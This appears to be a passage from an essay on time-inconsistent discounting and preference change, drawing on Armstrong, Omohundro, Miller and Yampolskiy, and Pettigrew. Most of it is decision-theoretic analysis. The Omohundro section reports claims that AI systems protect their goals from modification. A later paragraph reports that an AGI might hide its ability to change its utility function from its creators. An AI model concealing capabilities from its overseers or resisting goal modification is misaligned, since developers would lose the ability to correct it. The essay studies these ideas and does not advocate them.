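A model from Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, shows why this matters. The agent receives a long-term reward L and a short-term reward S, and discounts S much faster. Food and drugs often provide rewards of the second kind. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the agent's value for its future is the sum, over every delay D, of

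L × 0.9ᴰ + S × 0.5ᴰ

Each day the agent starts counting delays from zero again, much as Pitis's procrastinator does. Suppose on day 3 it must choose between a short-term pleasure worth 10 and progress on a long-term project worth 6.

| Day of evaluation | Pleasure on day 3 | Progress on day 3 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 4.37 | Progress |
| 1 | 2.50 | 4.86 | Progress |
| 2 | 5.00 | 5.40 | Progress |
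| 3 | 10.00 | 6.00 | Pleasure |

The simplest repair is to freeze the weights, after which the agent will never again reverse its ranking of two dated rewards. If it freezes them on day 0, it keeps using the weights 1.25/10 and 4.37/6 for day 3, so it chooses progress when the day comes. But if it waits until day 3 to freeze them, it chooses pleasure.

The two frozen agents began with the same formula and are both now consistent, but they also disagree later. Suppose that on day 6 they can choose between a feast worth 40 in short-term pleasure and, again, progress worth 6. The agent that froze on day 0 values the feast at 0.6 and the progress at 3.2, so it works. The agent that froze on day 3 values them at 5.0 and 4.4, so it goes to the feast.

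Armstrong objects that freezing eventually amounts to forgetting the short-term reward, much as Pitis's rule leaves play with almost no weight after ten days. Vanessa Kosoy replied that freezing is correct by definition, because an agent that has to design a new agent now should design one that follows the utility function it follows now. That is a good argument for freezing on day 0, but on day 3 it is an equally good argument for freezing the weights of day 3.

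Armstrong considers two other repairs. The agent could discount both rewards at the same rate, but it would then prefer the pleasure from day 0 onwards, because 10 is more than 6 and equal discounting preserves the order. Or it could look at how it has been living and design a new reward function that keeps roughly the same proportion of work and indulgence, with less waste. This might suit someone who sees her indulgences as part of who she is. But the reversals partly produced the old proportion, so someone who regrets those reversals has little reason to preserve it.

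*Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* also points out that if an agent freezes its discounting at today's date, then in a century it should search frantically for a time machine, because anything it could achieve by then would count for almost nothing. The post suggests that designers should instead keep adjusting the agent's preferences so that it always discounts from the present, and compensate it in utility for any loss the change causes. This removes the agent's reason to resist, but its preferences keep shifting by design.

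### Choosing whether to choose later

An online puzzle is about how far an agent should defer to preferences it doesn't yet have. You prefer A to C and C to B. You can take C now, or you can choose between A and B later. If you wait, an angel will first change your preferences so that you like B best and A least, and you will choose B.

One answer is to take C, because waiting is certain to give you the outcome you now like least. If you deferred to your later preferences, you might also have to turn down a simple gift of $10 in favor of $100 from someone who will murder everyone you love and give you a pill that stops you caring about them.

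The other answer is to wait, because your utility function will still be yours after the angel changes it. B will then be the best outcome for you, while C is only middling. Suppose you like apples more than chocolate and chocolate more than bananas. If a pill could make bananas your favourite, you would probably rather take it and eat a banana than settle for chocolate.

A defender of the first answer can reply that the pill changes only how bananas taste. You wanted to eat something that tasted good, and you still do. But one could describe almost any change of preference as a change in some inner taste and claim that the true utility function had stayed the same. A more useful test is whether the change gives you more of what you already wanted. The banana pill passes because it gives you a tastier snack, but the other pill fails because it doesn't save anyone you love.

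In the 60-or-100 example, the passing of time takes the place of the angel. Suppose that on day 0 someone offers the agent a guaranteed 80 on day 12 if it gives up its choice between the 60 and the 100. On day 0 the agent values the 80 at 11.4 and the 60 that it would otherwise end up with at 10. On day 10 it would prefer the 60, which it would value at 60, to the 80, which it would value at 40. By the same test, the agent should accept the 80, because nothing in the example suggests that the 60 becomes more enjoyable as it gets closer. The wine is a harder case because, if a craving makes it more pleasant at seven o'clock, the woman's evening preference partly reflects a pleasure that she could have valued at breakfast too.

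### What it means to preserve a utility function

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argues that self-improving AI systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, and that almost all of them will protect those functions from modification. He gave his reasons in a talk the following year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Rivals can exploit an agent's irrational preferences, and natural selection tends to remove them, but these pressures affect only weaknesses that someone is already exploiting. A system that can inspect its own design can look for every possible weakness and remove those that don't take too many resources to fix.

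Omohundro thinks that once such a system has a clear goal, it has strong reason to keep it. If a system that loves books acquired the goal of burning them, it would work against what it now wants. He allows a few exceptions. For example, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and reveal this to others to deter them from harming it.

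In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) object to the assumption that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broadly human or greater abilities, would start with consistent preferences. They point out that an agent whose preferences reverse over time can still be rational by economists' usual definition. An AGI might also take its preferences from humans, who often reverse theirs. And if its utility function emerged unpredictably from its code, Miller and Yampolskiy think the function would almost certainly be inconsistent over time, because most ways of discounting the future are.

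This last argument is weak. Most possible discount functions are inconsistent, but this doesn't show that training or design is likely to produce one of them. A machine that gives equal weight to all dates is consistent, and so is one whose designers use exponential discounting because it is easy to calculate.

If an AGI does have such preferences, it can't rely on its future self to carry out its plans. Miller and Yampolskiy add that it can't simply approve of what that future self will prefer. If it did, those would already be its present preferences, and there would be no inconsistency. Their AGI discounts a reward t periods away by 1/(1 + t), and they propose that it could change this to

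1 / (1 + t + m)

where m is the number of periods since the change. As each reward gets one period closer, t falls by one and m rises by one, so the reward's weight stays the same. If the 60-or-100 agent made the equivalent change on day 0, it would still value the 60 at 10 and the 100 at 14.3 on day 10, and would wait. It would also become steadily more patient about new offers. By day 100 it would give up an immediate 60 for anything above 61.2 in two days, while the original agent would still demand more than 120.

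Omohundro's claim that an agent will preserve its utility function is ambiguous for an agent like this. The agent could keep its formula, which measures every delay from the present, and keep reversing its preferences, or it could change the formula to preserve today's ranking of dated rewards. His reasoning favours changing the formula, because the present one will later work against what the agent wants today. Miller and Yampolskiy reach the same conclusion by treating the agent's future selves as other agents, whose behaviour it can influence by altering its preferences. They disagree with him mainly about where such an agent would start.

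*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) questions whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it still has. This argument helps to justify the 60-or-100 agent's choice on day 10, when it no longer prefers the 100, but is less help on day 0. If the agent could prevent the reversal without giving anything up and didn't, it would be neglecting a means to something it still wanted.

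### What could stop the process

If the agent is a series of selves, the first self able to rewrite the agent wins, because the later selves are not yet present to object. The couple in the second car can each block a change that favours the other only because both are there. Once the agent has frozen its preferences on day 0, no self on day 10 wants to unfreeze them. A later self can interfere only if the work is unfinished when its turn comes. For instance, a drinker who begins a month-long course of treatment in the morning can abandon it that evening.

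The agent may also find it easier to restrict its later options than to rewrite itself. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AGI might even make its future self less intelligent or feed it worse information, so that the future self would do better to follow the old plan than to trust its own judgment. This is dangerous if the future self ends up in a situation the plan doesn't cover.

Even an inexpensive rewrite may not seem worth it to the agent. Suppose the 60-or-100 agent can pay 1 unit today, and again every ten days, to remove the option of taking the 60. It discounts later fees so steeply that, on day 0, avoiding the first ten is worth only 1.51 units to it, so it won't pay more than that for a rewrite that makes them unnecessary.

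Now suppose the rewrite costs 1.4 units. Doing it today is better than never doing it, but the same discounting that gives the agent a reason to do the rewrite also makes it prefer to wait. If it pays today's fee and does the rewrite on day 10, the total cost as it appears today is only 1 + 1.4/6 = 1.23 units. On day 10 it faces almost the same calculation. If it naively expects to do the rewrite next time, it will keep putting it off and may pay all ten fees.

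Miller and Yampolskiy list further obstacles. An AGI's creators may have prevented it from changing its utility function, or it may hide its ability to do so until it no longer fears them. The change may damage its other goals. The AGI may also be too busy, since the universe is expanding and every moment's delay puts some resources permanently out of reach. Even m could cause trouble if an AGI sent a copy of itself on a very fast journey, because less time would pass for the copy and the two might disagree when it returned.

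A sophisticated planner may see little need for a rewrite. Lattimore and Hutter, in *Time Consistent Discounting*, study discount functions that change with an agent's age, as the frozen function does. They agree that inconsistency can lead to very poor behaviour, but prove that an agent that knows its discounting is inconsistent still has a rational policy to follow. They also show that nearly consistent discounting leads to nearly consistent behaviour. The pressure should therefore weaken as an agent approaches consistency, and the agent may stop before it is fully consistent.

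Markets can make behaviour more consistent without changing preferences, since an agent that can borrow cheaply against the 100 has no reason to take the 60 on day 10. Miller and Yampolskiy show that anyone who can borrow and lend at a fixed rate will treat money as an exponential discounter does. This doesn't help the woman with the wine, because she can't borrow or lend a clear head.

### Giving weight to several selves

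Freezing today's weights favours whichever self acts first, and philosophers who study foreseen changes of preference have asked whether an agent ought to do better. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss Anne, who would now rather travel than have a child but expects that if she had one, she would prefer to settle down. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs endorses the same principle as freezing. He thinks Anne should act only on her present preferences, even if this means preventing her future self from getting what she wants.

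Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed that someone in Anne's position should ask which preferences she would prefer to have. This seems to work for the woman with the wine, who would probably rather not want it. But these higher-order preferences can change too. If at seven she is glad to be someone who enjoys a drink, she still has to decide which self to listen to.

In his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew proposes averaging the utilities of past, present and possible future selves. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this by giving Anne's past self a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.6 and her future self 0.3. If her past and future selves each value settling down at 2 and travelling at 1, and her present self has the opposite values, settling down scores 1.4 and travelling scores 1.6, so Anne should travel. If there is an even chance that her future self would instead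 value settling down at 5, the score for settling down rises to 1.85, so she should settle down and have the child.

Applying this method to the 60-or-100 agent means averaging its values on day 0 and day 10. On the original scale, the day 10 values are so much larger that the 100 has the higher average only if day 0 gets more than 70% of the weight. If we rescale each day's values so that the favourite reward counts as 1, day 0 needs only more than about 36%. With equal weights, then, the agent should take the 60 on the original scale but wait for the 100 after rescaling. Isaacs objects more generally that the usual theory of utility gives no way to compare one person's units with another's. Pettigrew thinks the comparison is easier between a person's own selves, since people have more insight into their own past minds than into anyone else's.

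Averaging may not end the reversals either. Pettigrew gives more weight to selves that are closely connected to the present one, for example by memories and shared values, and the present self changes. Suppose that on each day the agent gives 70% of the weight to that day's preferences and 30% to the other day's. On the rescaled values, it still prefers the 100 on day 0 and the 60 on day 10. If it gives that day's preferences only 60%, it prefers the 100 on both days. Pettigrew holds that rationality places few strict limits on these weights, so an agent could follow his method and still reverse.
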